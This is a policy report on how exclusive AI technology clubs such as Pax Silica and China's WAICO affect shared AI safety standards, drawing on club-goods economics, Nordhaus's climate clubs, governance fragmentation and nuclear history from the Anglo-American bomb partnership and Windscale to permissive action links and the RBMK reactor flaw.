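# Exclusive technology clubs and security alliances in AI, and their effect on shared safety standards

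## What a technology club is, and what a shared safety standard consists of

At the end of 2026, governments are working out in small groups who may have advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and on what terms. On November 15, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI. All ten take part in Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain coalition dating from December 2025 (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). China leads a different group, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on July 16 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). The American and Chinese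 governments also deal with each other directly, and in September their presidents agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

A technology club is a group of countries that share a technology, or control over it, among themselves and withhold it from others. A shared safety standard is a rule, test or practice that developers in rival countries all follow to prevent serious harm from AI. Scholars and officials disagree about how clubs affect safety. Some worry that clubs make shared standards harder to reach, while others hope that a few countries can agree on a demanding standard that the rest will later adopt.

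### Club goods and technology clubs

The word "club" comes from economics. A private good, such as a loaf of bread, benefits only the person who consumes it. A pure public good benefits everyone in reach, whether or not they paid; Essential Scholars' *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) gives national defence as the leading example. James M. Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) developed a theory of the goods in between. A swimming pool is the usual example. Many people can use it at once, a fence easily keeps out those who have not paid, and past a certain number each new swimmer makes the pool a little worse for the others. Economists call a good with these features a club good.

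In Buchanan's model the members split the cost equally, so each of *s* members pays *C/s* for a pool costing *C*. A new member lowers everyone's share but adds to the crowding. The best club size is where the extra crowding just cancels the extra saving. A larger pool has room for more swimmers, so the members have to choose the pool size and the club size together.

Advanced chips fit this description fairly well, since supply is short and a chip that goes to one country cannot go to another. Technical knowledge fits it badly, because one laboratory can use a training method without leaving less of it for others. Members keep such methods to themselves because of rivalry rather than crowding, since a method's military or commercial value to them falls once a competitor has it too.

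Members of a technology club often have an incentive to share safety knowledge with outsiders. If a laboratory finds out how to stop its model from helping someone make a dangerous virus, its own country is safer when foreign laboratories also know the method, because an epidemic that starts abroad can cross the border. A club that guards all its knowledge therefore withholds some that its members would benefit from sharing. But it is hard to separate what to share from what to guard. For example, a good test of whether a model has dangerous biological knowledge is also a partial list of what a weapon-maker has to get right.

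Technology clubs are easy to confuse with other groupings. Members of a military alliance may share weapons technology, but their main commitment is to defend one another. A minilateral forum, such as the G7 group of large industrial democracies, is small and issues common positions, and outsiders lose little more than a say in its discussions. A universal body, such as the United Nations, is open to every state. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) set a stricter test for a universal system of rules. All relevant countries must be subject to the same regulations, take part in the same decisions and accept a core of common commitments. They found that hardly any real system passes. Even the convention on the rights of the child, which had 193 parties when they wrote, lacked the United States and Somalia.

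### What an AI club can withhold

Chips come first, along with compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. The United States sells China some advanced chips under licence and refuses to sell others. In November 2026 the most advanced US chip that China could buy was Nvidia's H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "second tier", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

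A government can also restrict access to the models themselves, especially frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. This is simple while a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can refuse customers access. Once the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and nobody can withdraw it.

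The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), count "knowledge" among the sensitive technologies they mean to protect, along with goods, software and materials.

The last is a say in the rules. A country may have all the chips it can pay for and still have to meet tests that others wrote. UN Secretary-General António Guterres objected to this in Shanghai the day after the WAICO signing, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). A vote, unlike a chip, costs nothing to manufacture, but members who grant one give up some control over the rules.

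### The parts of a safety standard

Governments often announce agreement on AI safety when they have agreed only that some danger exists. A standard that developers could follow and inspectors could check has at least six parts. The table illustrates them with an invented example in which two blocs both want to stop AI from helping an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Each bloc is a group of countries whose technology policies are aligned with one another and opposed to the other bloc's.

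| Part | What it fixes | Bloc A | Bloc B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | The harm to prevent | Help for untrained virus-makers | Help for untrained virus-makers |
| Threshold | The point at which a model is too dangerous to release | The model at least doubles the number of beginners who complete a laboratory task | The model scores above 55%, the expert average, on a written exam |
| Test | How testers measure it | A trial with 200 volunteers, half of them using the model; safeguards off | 400 exam questions; safeguards on |
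| Disclosure | Who sees the results | The members' safety institutes | One national ministry |
| Incident reporting | Whom the developer must tell of an accident, and how soon | A joint office, within 3 days | The ministry, within 15 days |
| Enforcement | What a breach costs | The licence to buy chips | A fine and a sales ban |

Suppose a company in Bloc A finishes a model that scores 70% on the exam but gives little practical help. Of the 100 volunteers who use it, 12 complete the laboratory task, compared with 10 of the 100 who work without it. Bloc A allows its release, but Bloc B would forbid it. A company in Bloc B finishes a second model, which refuses nearly every exam question and scores 5%. With its safeguards off, 30 of 100 volunteers complete the task, compared with 10 of 100 without it. Bloc B allows this model, but Bloc A would forbid it. Neither bloc is lax, yet each sees the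 other release a model that its own rules would have stopped. Neither can find out why, because the blocs don't share their test results.

Disclosure and enforcement also depend on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. The London policy institute Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. On that view, two governments could agree on the items in the first three rows of the table and still be unable to agree on the rest.

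A real agreement from November 2026 has the same gaps. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved when militaries use AI. In a sentence quoted by The Straits Times, Bessent spoke of both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" when describing the deal, which are two different thresholds. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the rule will work.

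### How a club could lower shared standards

Following the economics of knowledge, a technology club affects shared safety standards most directly by keeping its safety methods inside the club with everything else, so that outsiders build powerful models without those methods.

Exclusion can also speed up the race. A country that cannot buy the best chips or models has a reason to build its own quickly, which can leave less time for testing. Members, too, are under pressure to protect their lead over their nearest rival. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On the other hand, a developer two years ahead can spend six months on tests without losing its lead, while one two weeks ahead cannot. Only actual cases can show whether a club gives its members that much time and whether they use it for safety.

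Outsiders may respond by forming a counter-bloc, a grouping that exists at least partly because of their exclusion. WAICO may be one. When VOA reported on the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposes closed and exclusive groupings. But according to Gokce, China first proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed. If WAICO is a response to exclusion, it must be a response to something earlier, such as the American limits on chip sales.

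Two sets of institutions will tend to write two sets of tests, with the results shown in the invented example. The Hamburg research institute GIGA (2025) argues that this is already happening, and that fragmented national AI strategies hinder global standardisation because the United States, China and the European Union increasingly use AI as a tool of influence. GIGA also warns of a lasting split between "AI-empowered" and "AI-marginalised" countries. The government of a marginalised country may reject even a sensible rule as illegitimate because the rule-makers never consulted it, and may suspect that the rule exists to keep the country behind.

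### How a club could raise them

Small groups agree faster and can agree on more. Political scientists contrast "narrow but deep" agreements with "broad but shallow" ones, which everybody signs because they demand little. Chatham House sees a risk of shallow agreements at the United Nations, where the need for consensus pulls negotiators toward the lowest common denominator. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation on AI among like-minded economic and security allies, and narrower common ground in any body with more countries. They make an exception for military AI, where they think no broad consensus is possible until the United States and China agree.

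A small group's standard can spread because others copy it. The usual example is the "Brussels effect", the European Union's record of writing rules that companies and governments elsewhere end up following. Chatham House reports that this has yet to happen with AI, and that many likely imitators have turned away from hard regulation or toward deals with Washington and Beijing. Copying is evidently not automatic, which is the reason to look at clubs that give outsiders a motive to adopt their standards.

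The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, supplied the theory of such a club. His problem was free-riding: a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price of

*p* = *θγ*,

where *γ* is the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide and *θ* is the country's share of world output. With ten countries of equal size, each charges a tenth of the efficient price. With countries of the sizes they really have, the average comes to about 12% of it.

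Voluntary coalitions do not solve this problem. Each new member raises the price the coalition should charge, because the damage to one more country now counts, and the higher price makes leaving more attractive. When all countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three are stable. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox.

His remedy is for members to adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that do not. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions under four target prices and eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any target price, because each was better off outside. With a target of $25 a tonne and the other rich countries already in the club, for example, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining. At a target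 of $100 a tonne, even the 10% tariff failed to bring in every region, and at middling tariffs the average world carbon price was lower than under a $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff.

Nordhaus's club admits any country that adopts its carbon price. An AI club on this pattern would offer chips or model access to any country whose developers met its safety standard. Existing technology clubs tend to admit allies instead, so a rival that ran every required safety test would still be denied chips, and the club gives it no reason to run them. Compliance is also harder to measure, because AI safety has no single number, like a carbon price, that both sides can check.

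One of Nordhaus's other conditions for a successful club is that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at low cost to themselves. Chip controls have trouble meeting that condition. Before the American rules of November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The simulation also leaves out retaliation. China can restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment. It extended its suspension of those curbs on November 24, while a researcher at its Commerce Ministry said that "we do have many options".

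### Three types of fragmentation

Clubs add to fragmentation, the division of governance among bodies with different members, rules or tests for the same problem. Biermann and colleagues treat fragmentation as a matter of degree and distinguish three types by how closely the institutions fit together, whether their basic norms conflict, and whether the major powers support the same institutions.

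In *synergistic* fragmentation, nearly every country belongs to one core institution, and the other institutions fit under it. One example is the protection of the ozone layer, where the 1987 Montreal Protocol and its later amendments, each with fewer parties than the protocol, all belong to one convention. In *cooperative* fragmentation, the institutions are loosely linked, and some important countries stay outside the main one but still work with it. Climate policy fit this description in 2009, when the United States belonged to the UN climate convention but had rejected its Kyoto Protocol. In *conflictive* fragmentation, the institutions are largely unconnected, have contradictory norms, and are each backed by major powers. For plant genetic resources, one treaty affirms states' rights over their biological resources, another strengthens intellectual property, and each camp has kept signing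 agreements to reinforce its side.

The ozone case is the most useful of these for thinking about clubs, because Biermann and colleagues treat it both as a model of a well-integrated system and as a warning about starting with a small group. Rich countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol quickly among themselves. Two years later, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined out of the 13 developing countries whose use of ozone-destroying chemicals seemed to be rising fastest. China and India agreed to ratify only after substantial changes to the treaty's basic structure. Almost every country did adopt the small group's standard, but the group had to renegotiate it for countries that had no part in the original agreement.

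Such outcomes are rare. A later review of the research, *Governance Fragmentation* by Biermann, van Driel and colleagues, found many cooperative and conflictive cases but few synergistic ones. It also describes how institutions in forest policy are compatible on vague norms such as sustainability but clash over concrete ones such as the role of civil society, a mixture that resembles the invented example of the two blocs.

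Kerry and colleagues are less troubled by this. They want many overlapping AI bodies, modeled on the internet, because duplication allows experiments and the failure of one body does not bring down the rest. But the internet's separate networks can exchange traffic because they all use the same protocols. Many AI bodies could likewise coexist harmlessly if each could interpret the others' test results.

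### Five questions for every case

An observer can put the same questions to any technology club, whether its members share bomb designs or AI chips.

1. **Who was in?** The ground for admission counts as much as the list of names, since a club that admits countries for safe conduct creates an incentive that a club of allies does not.
2. **What did the members withhold?** It may be hardware, access, knowledge, a say in the rules, or several of these together.
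3. **What happened to safety knowledge?** It can stay inside with the rest, leak out, or reach rivals because the members decided to send it.
4. **How did outsiders respond?** They can join, imitate, retaliate, build their own technology or found a counter-bloc. Dates help here, because a response cannot come before the exclusion that supposedly caused it.
5. **Did standards draw apart or together?** The answer may differ for each of the six parts of a standard, and it calls for a comparison with what rival countries would probably have done had the club never existed.

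## Britain and the American bomb, 1943 to 1958

The United States and Britain shared their work on the atomic bomb from 1943, stopped sharing most of it in 1946 and started again in 1958. Britain's worst reactor accident happened near the end of its years outside this first nuclear technology club, so the case offers some evidence on whether exclusion makes a country less safe.

### The Quebec Agreement

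Britain began a bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, before the much larger American one overtook it. On August 19, 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in Quebec to combine the two projects. The *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) committed the two countries never to use the bomb against each other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to share information about it with a third party.

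The agreement set different rules for different kinds of information. Members of a new Combined Policy Committee and their technical advisers would share everything, and scientists in different countries who worked on the same part of the project would share information freely. The committee would approve arrangements for sharing information about the design, construction and operation of large plants case by case. Britain would want those plant designs after the war. Churchill also let the American president decide Britain's share of any post-war industrial benefits, since the United States was paying most of the cost.

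Canada did not sign the agreement, but Churchill suggested that a Canadian minister, C. D. Howe, sit on the committee beside three Americans and two Britons. Churchill sent Prime Minister Mackenzie King a secret copy, with a letter now in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). Canada therefore had a say in allocating materials but no right of consent over the bomb's use.

A year later, in a note reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb as a step toward international control. They also promised each other full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat. Few people knew of either document. The British government published the Quebec Agreement only in 1954, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*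 (1943).

### How Congress closed the club

In November 1945 President Harry Truman, King and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, recounts how Attlee and Truman then disagreed about what the phrase meant. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work at home during the war and now deserved help with its plants. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping to build a plutonium reactor. American officials also worried that reactors in Britain would be vulnerable in a future war. They would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which would make it public and might upset the talks on international control. So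 the American government was already refusing to share plant information in the spring of 1946, before Congress had passed any law on the subject.

Congress was then writing a law on atomic energy. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that it had rejected a first bill because it gave the military too much power. It had then taken up another, from Senator Brien McMahon, that many of the bomb's scientists preferred. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and in March British police arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had passed on secrets from the wartime project. The chronology in Restricted Data's *Liminal 1946* (2013) dates the bill's severe secrecy provision to April, when the bill was in committee. Truman signed the McMahon Act on August 1.

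The Act created a legal category, "restricted data", covering atomic weapons, the materials that fuel them and the use of those materials to produce power. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, describes Section 10 of the Act as an uneasy compromise. The section encouraged the spread of scientific data but prohibited exchanges with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It made no exception for wartime partners. Washington similarly refused Britain an exemption from its restrictions on AI models in 2026.

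Congress passed the Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. At a closed committee session on May 5, 1947, Senator Tom Connally was astonished to learn that the British knew how to make the bomb. A week later Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the same committee that Britain had a veto over its use. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper were outraged, and urged the administration to get out of the agreement and to make Britain give up its share of uranium ore from the Belgian Congo in return for economic aid. The senators' reaction suggests that Congress would not have spared Britain in 1946 even if it had been better informed.

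### The Baruch Plan

The Act made sharing conditional on safeguards, which were under negotiation at the United Nations. An American report of early 1946 had proposed controlling the bomb through its materials. *Restricted Data* compares that plan to the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, except that no country could keep weapons, and stresses that it did not rely on secrecy. The financier Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the UN. Under his plan, an international authority would inspect and manage uranium mines, refineries and power reactors everywhere. No government could veto its operations, and violators would face "swift, certain and condign punishment".

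The main dispute was about the order of events. The United States would destroy its bombs only at the end of a series of stages, once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to start with a ban on making and using bombs, with controls to follow. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, also insisted on keeping the veto. In March 1947 he called the plan a scheme to perpetuate exclusive American control and said that its inspections would meddle intolerably in countries' domestic affairs. His counter-offer that June would have let each country run its own atomic programme, with inspectors whose access remained subject to the veto. The UN commission had approved its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but in May 1948 it announced an impasse.

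It is unclear whether the Anglo-American club helped to defeat the plan. The American monopoly gave Gromyko an argument against it. But the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, concluded from watching the Soviet delegation that Moscow would never open its territory to inspectors. If he was right, American generosity toward Britain or anyone else would have changed little. Friendly delegations complained that Baruch had overridden them and given them no part in drafting the plan.

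The UN talks held back the club more than the reverse. In 1946 American officials refused Britain a new agreement, partly to protect the talks. In August 1947 the diplomat George Kennan judged that fourteen months of talks had been fruitless and recommended a return to close relations with Britain and Canada.

### Britain builds its own

The McMahon Act probably hardened a British decision to build the bomb that national prestige had already made likely. A secret cabinet committee on the bomb existed in August 1945, and according to Arneson, Britain announced its decision to build plutonium reactors while the allies were still negotiating, months before Truman signed the Act. Ministers formally decided to make a bomb in January 1947, after the Act was signed. These dates only partly fit the common description of Britain's programme as a reaction to the Act. Hampshire (2022), for example,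 writes in *The story of the Windscale Piles* that the Act made the British government feel it had to go its own way, and that it planned its plutonium reactors as a result.

The work had high priority. The first reactor at Harwell, the British research centre, used steel intended for repairs to Parliament, according to Martin-Haugh's *A history of particle and nuclear physics at Harwell and RAL*. The reactor started up in August 1947.

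Britain could also trade its share of the Congo ore. It had received half since 1946, and American plants needed more to run at capacity. In January 1948 the three governments agreed that all Congo production for two years would go to the United States and that Britain would give up its right of consent over the bomb. In return, the Americans agreed to share information in nine areas, including health and safety, the basic properties of reactor materials, and the design of some power reactors. The negotiators called the agreement a *modus vivendi*, a name suggested by the American Edmund Gullion. The British and Canadians disliked it because diplomats mostly use the term for arrangements between adversaries, though Gullion privately thought it accurate.

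Secrecy between the allies did little to keep secrets from the Soviet Union. When officials from the three countries met in Washington in November 1947 to agree on what each could declassify, the British delegation included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and was passing atomic secrets to Moscow. Donald Maclean, another Soviet spy, helped draft the principles of cooperation a month later. The three governments opened talks on a fuller partnership in autumn 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, but the talks failed in 1950, according to Hewlett and Duncan. Fuchs had confessed that January, which strengthened the case of Americans who thought British security too weak.

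Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. This did not reopen the club, because the United States tested a hydrogen device the next month and was again years ahead.

### The Windscale fire

The plutonium came from two reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the north-west coast of England. Each was a large block of graphite with fuel in horizontal channels, cooled by fans that blew air through the channels and up a chimney. Hampshire attributes the choice of air cooling to a shortage of land. A water-cooled reactor could have a serious accident if its water supply was interrupted, so it needed empty country around it, and Britain had no site with enough.

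Graphite in a reactor slows down neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. A neutron that hits a carbon atom hard enough knocks it out of its place in the crystal, and the displaced atom holds extra energy. This stored energy is called Wigner energy, after the physicist Eugene Wigner, who discovered the effect. When the graphite gets warm enough, atoms slip back into place and give off heat, which warms the graphite around them and frees more atoms. To keep the energy from building up and escaping on its own, the Windscale operators periodically heated the reactor to release it in a controlled way.

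In October 1957 the eighth such release at Windscale led to a fire. A committee under William Penney, who had led the design of the British bomb, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits, according to the record of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. It concluded that the operators had applied heat a second time too soon and too fast. Most likely a fuel can burst and the exposed uranium began to burn. About 120 channels were on fire before Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, had water pumped in, at the risk of an explosion. Radioactive iodine spread over the countryside, and officials had milk from nearby farms poured away. Estimates based on the amount of radioactivity released put eventual cancer deaths at about 100, though later studies of the population have found no such increase.

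Accounts differ on how much the Americans had told Britain about stored energy. Some popular ones have them warning of precisely this kind of fire. A history in Nuclear Engineering International, which draws on the work of the historian Lorna Arnold, says the pile was built before Wigner releases were known. Both could be partly true if British designers had heard of the effect but did not know how it would behave in a pile like theirs.

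The McMahon Act did not stop the two countries from discussing safety. At the declassification conference in 1947, the British and Canadians seemed to want information on health and safety more than on any other subject. The nine areas opened in 1948 covered moderators, such as graphite. In *Talking to Chadwick about General Groves (Part 1)*, Teller recalled chairing an American committee on reactor safety and travelling to England for a joint meeting on reactor safety in the summer of 1949. At least one precaution may have come from such contacts. John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, returned from a trip to the United States convinced that the Windscale chimneys needed filters. The chimneys were already well advanced, so builders had to put the filters at the top, and engineers called them "Cockcroft's follies". In 1957 the filters caught much of the radioactive dust, though not the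 iodine that contaminated the milk. The two governments had also had an agreement on civil nuclear cooperation since 1955.

The Americans did withhold help with building and running plutonium reactors, and Windscale's operators had little such experience. Some knowledge of graphite also stayed secret for a long time. It was the summer of 1958 before British specialists visited the Argonne laboratory near Chicago for classified talks on how the temperature of graphite affects a reactor.

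Still, there is little evidence that the cut-off contributed to the fire, and neither Arnold's nor David Mosey's explanation depends on information the Americans withheld. Arnold concluded that the precise cause remains unclear, that an accident had become inevitable, and that the government blamed the operators unfairly. Mosey, who spent decades in the Canadian nuclear industry, attributed the fire to confused responsibility for safety. He noted that the man in charge of a tricky procedure had fewer than a hundred words of written guidance.

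The case for an indirect effect is stronger. British ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb before a test ban could prevent one, so the pile was also making tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in such bombs. Managers changed the fuel to raise output and dismissed warnings from their technical staff. Penney's committee could not rule out that a cartridge for making tritium had started the fire. Ministers had several reasons for wanting the bomb, including the hope of regaining American cooperation.

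The prospect of readmission also affected what the public learned. In late October 1957, the week Penney finished his report on the fire, President Dwight Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to relax the McMahon Act. The UK Atomic Energy Authority wanted to publish the report in full. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan feared that it would shake public confidence, and he was keenly aware that it could damage the new understanding with Washington. He withheld it even from Christopher Hinton, who had overseen the building of the piles and now ran the electricity industry. He promised Parliament the "fullest possible information" and offered a "less technical version" (Hansard, 1957). The full report stayed secret for about thirty years. The wish to join a club gave the government a reason to hide safety knowledge, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence that exclusion caused the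 fire.

### Back inside

Congress amended the law on July 2, 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. Under the agreement, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (1959), each country would give the other classified information needed to improve its design and manufacture of atomic weapons. The United States would also sell Britain a complete submarine reactor and share classified information on its safety features. As under the Quebec Agreement, neither country could pass what it received to another country without permission. A 1959 amendment, announced in Hansard's *Atomic Energy (Anglo-American Agreement)*, let Britain buy weapon parts other than warheads and allowed nuclear materials to move in both directions. The historian John Baylis called the 1958 agreement "one of the most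 remarkable agreements ever reached between two sovereign states". It remains in force, and IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) includes amendments up to July 2024.

The preamble notes that both countries had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain had tested its first successful hydrogen bomb design in November 1957, a month after the fire. It qualified for readmission because it was a military ally and had proved it could make the bomb alone. The terms did not depend on how safely it ran its reactors, so an ally in Britain's position had strong reasons to develop weapons quickly and little to gain from admitting an accident.

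### Delay or duplication?

In early 1947 the British diplomat Roger Makins gave the best contemporary estimate of how far exclusion set Britain back. He told Acheson that the American data were not indispensable, but would save Britain time, money and effort on problems the Americans had already solved. That seems about right. Britain first tested a bomb seven years after the United States and three years after the Soviet Union. With American plant designs it would probably have done so sooner, though nobody can say by how much.

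The policy failed to keep atomic plants out of Britain, which was what American officials most wanted from it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought such plants would be too close to a potential enemy and preferred that the ore go to American factories. Secretary of Defense James Forrestal even hoped that sharing information would persuade the British not to build. But Britain had two plutonium piles running by 1951, and its engineers had to learn for themselves how the piles behaved. Some of this duplicated work would have happened without the Act, since Britain already wanted its own reactors before it passed. American help might have made those reactors safer.

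Britain was also unusually well prepared for being excluded. Its scientists had worked on the wartime project and knew which routes to a bomb worked, so the Act mainly denied them the engineering. A country that had never taken part would have lost more time, and its engineers would have had fewer American colleagues to ask about safety.

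## Nuclear safety across the Cold War divide

Spies had told Moscow a good deal about the bomb, but Soviet engineers had no American colleagues to consult. The Soviet Union belonged to an opposing alliance and kept its nuclear work secret, often from its own operators. The two sides still shared some safety knowledge. In 1962 American officials let Moscow learn about the coded locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons. Serious cooperation on reactors began only after the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986.

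### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents the soldiers who hold a nuclear weapon from setting it off until a higher authority sends them the code. The earliest PALs were little more than locks on the control and firing systems, but engineers later built them deeper into the weapon. Some PALs encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, so a thief who cut out the lock would still lack that information. Other features wreck the weapon, without a nuclear explosion, if someone tampers with it.

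The United States first wanted the locks because it was worried about its own allies. It had sent nuclear weapons to NATO bases across Europe, some of them for allied forces to use. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group, show that officials feared an ally might seize a weapon or someone might make "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President John F. Kennedy halted further shipments until plans for the locks were under way. In June 1962, he signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which ordered PALs for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it.

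That December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech in Michigan. The administration hoped that the Soviet Union would hear of them and consider something similar. McNaughton explained what the locks were for without revealing anything about how to build a warhead. The Soviet Union later fitted its own code locks, though it is unclear how much the American example influenced that decision.

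The United States had a clear reason to tell Moscow about the locks on its nuclear weapons. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could destroy an American city and start a war neither government wanted. The United States gave up little by describing the locks, because they don't make a bomb more powerful or accurate. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) use the case as a precedent for AI. They argue that no country gains if a rival loses control of a very powerful system, so every country has a reason to spread methods for keeping control.

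One good objection to sharing weapon locks with a rival is that a government may deploy a weapon more readily once it trusts the lock. Kennedy, for example, had stopped sending weapons to Europe because they had no locks, and plans to add locks removed his reason for stopping. A rival given the same device might spread its weapons more widely or keep more of them ready to fire. The total risk could then go up even though each weapon was safer.

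The second objection is that detailed help reveals the weapon's design. An engineer can explain the idea of a coded lock without mentioning the warhead, but explaining how to fit one so that nobody can bypass it requires discussing the firing circuits and perhaps the layout of the parts around them. As PALs moved deeper into the weapon, a full description of the lock revealed more of the weapon's design.

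### Requests from China and Pakistan

American officials were more cautious in later cases. When China asked about PALs in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused to answer, fearing that it would reveal too much about American warheads. It did cooperate with China on less sensitive subjects. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission worked with China on the safety and regulation of power plants, while the American weapons laboratories began the first joint work on nuclear security. This work included methods of guarding and tracking nuclear material, which a country can use without learning about another's bombs. The laboratories' programme stopped at the end of the decade, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing weapon designs.

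Giving PALs to Pakistan also posed a legal problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the United States to help any country make nuclear weapons unless the treaty recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state, a status that China has but Pakistan lacks. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration considered offering Pakistan PALs and decided against it. Over the next six years it spent roughly $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training. Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable the weapons. Analysts believed that Pakistan stored its warheads in pieces during peacetime. If so, the first objection applied strongly, because good locks might have encouraged the army to keep them assembled.

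The United States told the Soviet Union, its main enemy, about permissive action links (PALs) in 1962, but later refused fuller help to Pakistan, which it was treating as an ally. The kind of knowledge involved helps explain this difference, which the degree of rivalry does not. Moscow got an idea that it could develop alone, while China and Pakistan would have received engineering help.

### The flaw in the RBMK

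In civil nuclear power, the Soviet Union was the side with a hazard to disclose. Its RBMK reactors, descended from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, used graphite to slow the neutrons and ordinary water to cool the core. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, so the chain reaction sped up, made more heat and boiled more water. In most Western reactors, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons, so boiling tends to slow the reaction.

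Reactivity is the surplus in a reactor's chain reaction, and it is zero when power is steady. A small share of the neutrons, written *β*, emerge after a delay, which gives the controls time to work. If reactivity rises above *β*, power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The RBMK's designers had calculated that the reactor would shut itself down if it lost all its water. Calculations from 1980 onward showed that the loss would instead add about 5*β* of reactivity. These figures come from a Soviet commission under the engineer N. A. Shteynberg, whose 1991 findings appear in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body.

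The control rods had a separate fault. Each had a neutron absorber at the top and a length of graphite below it. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Lowering the rod again replaced that water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorber could slow it. A full insertion took 18 seconds. Shteynberg's commission reported that an emergency shutdown could increase reactivity for the first eight seconds if too few rods were in the core beforehand.

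On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, had exposed part of the problem when it destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. The ministry that had built the reactor also made the country's nuclear weapons. In May 1976, one of its commissions discussed the effect of steam and the need for a faster shutdown system. Shteynberg's commission later took this discussion as evidence that the ministry's experts knew the design was at fault. The operators of other RBMKs never learned the real causes of the accident.

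The operators at Leningrad had made mistakes too. They had run the reactor with far fewer rods in the core than the rules required. *Аварія на Ленінградській АЕС (1975) у контексті передумов Чорнобиля* (Yusov, 2024), a Ukrainian history of the accident, assigns a key role to one control engineer. But operators at other plants who heard only about a bad channel had no reason to change how they handled their rods.

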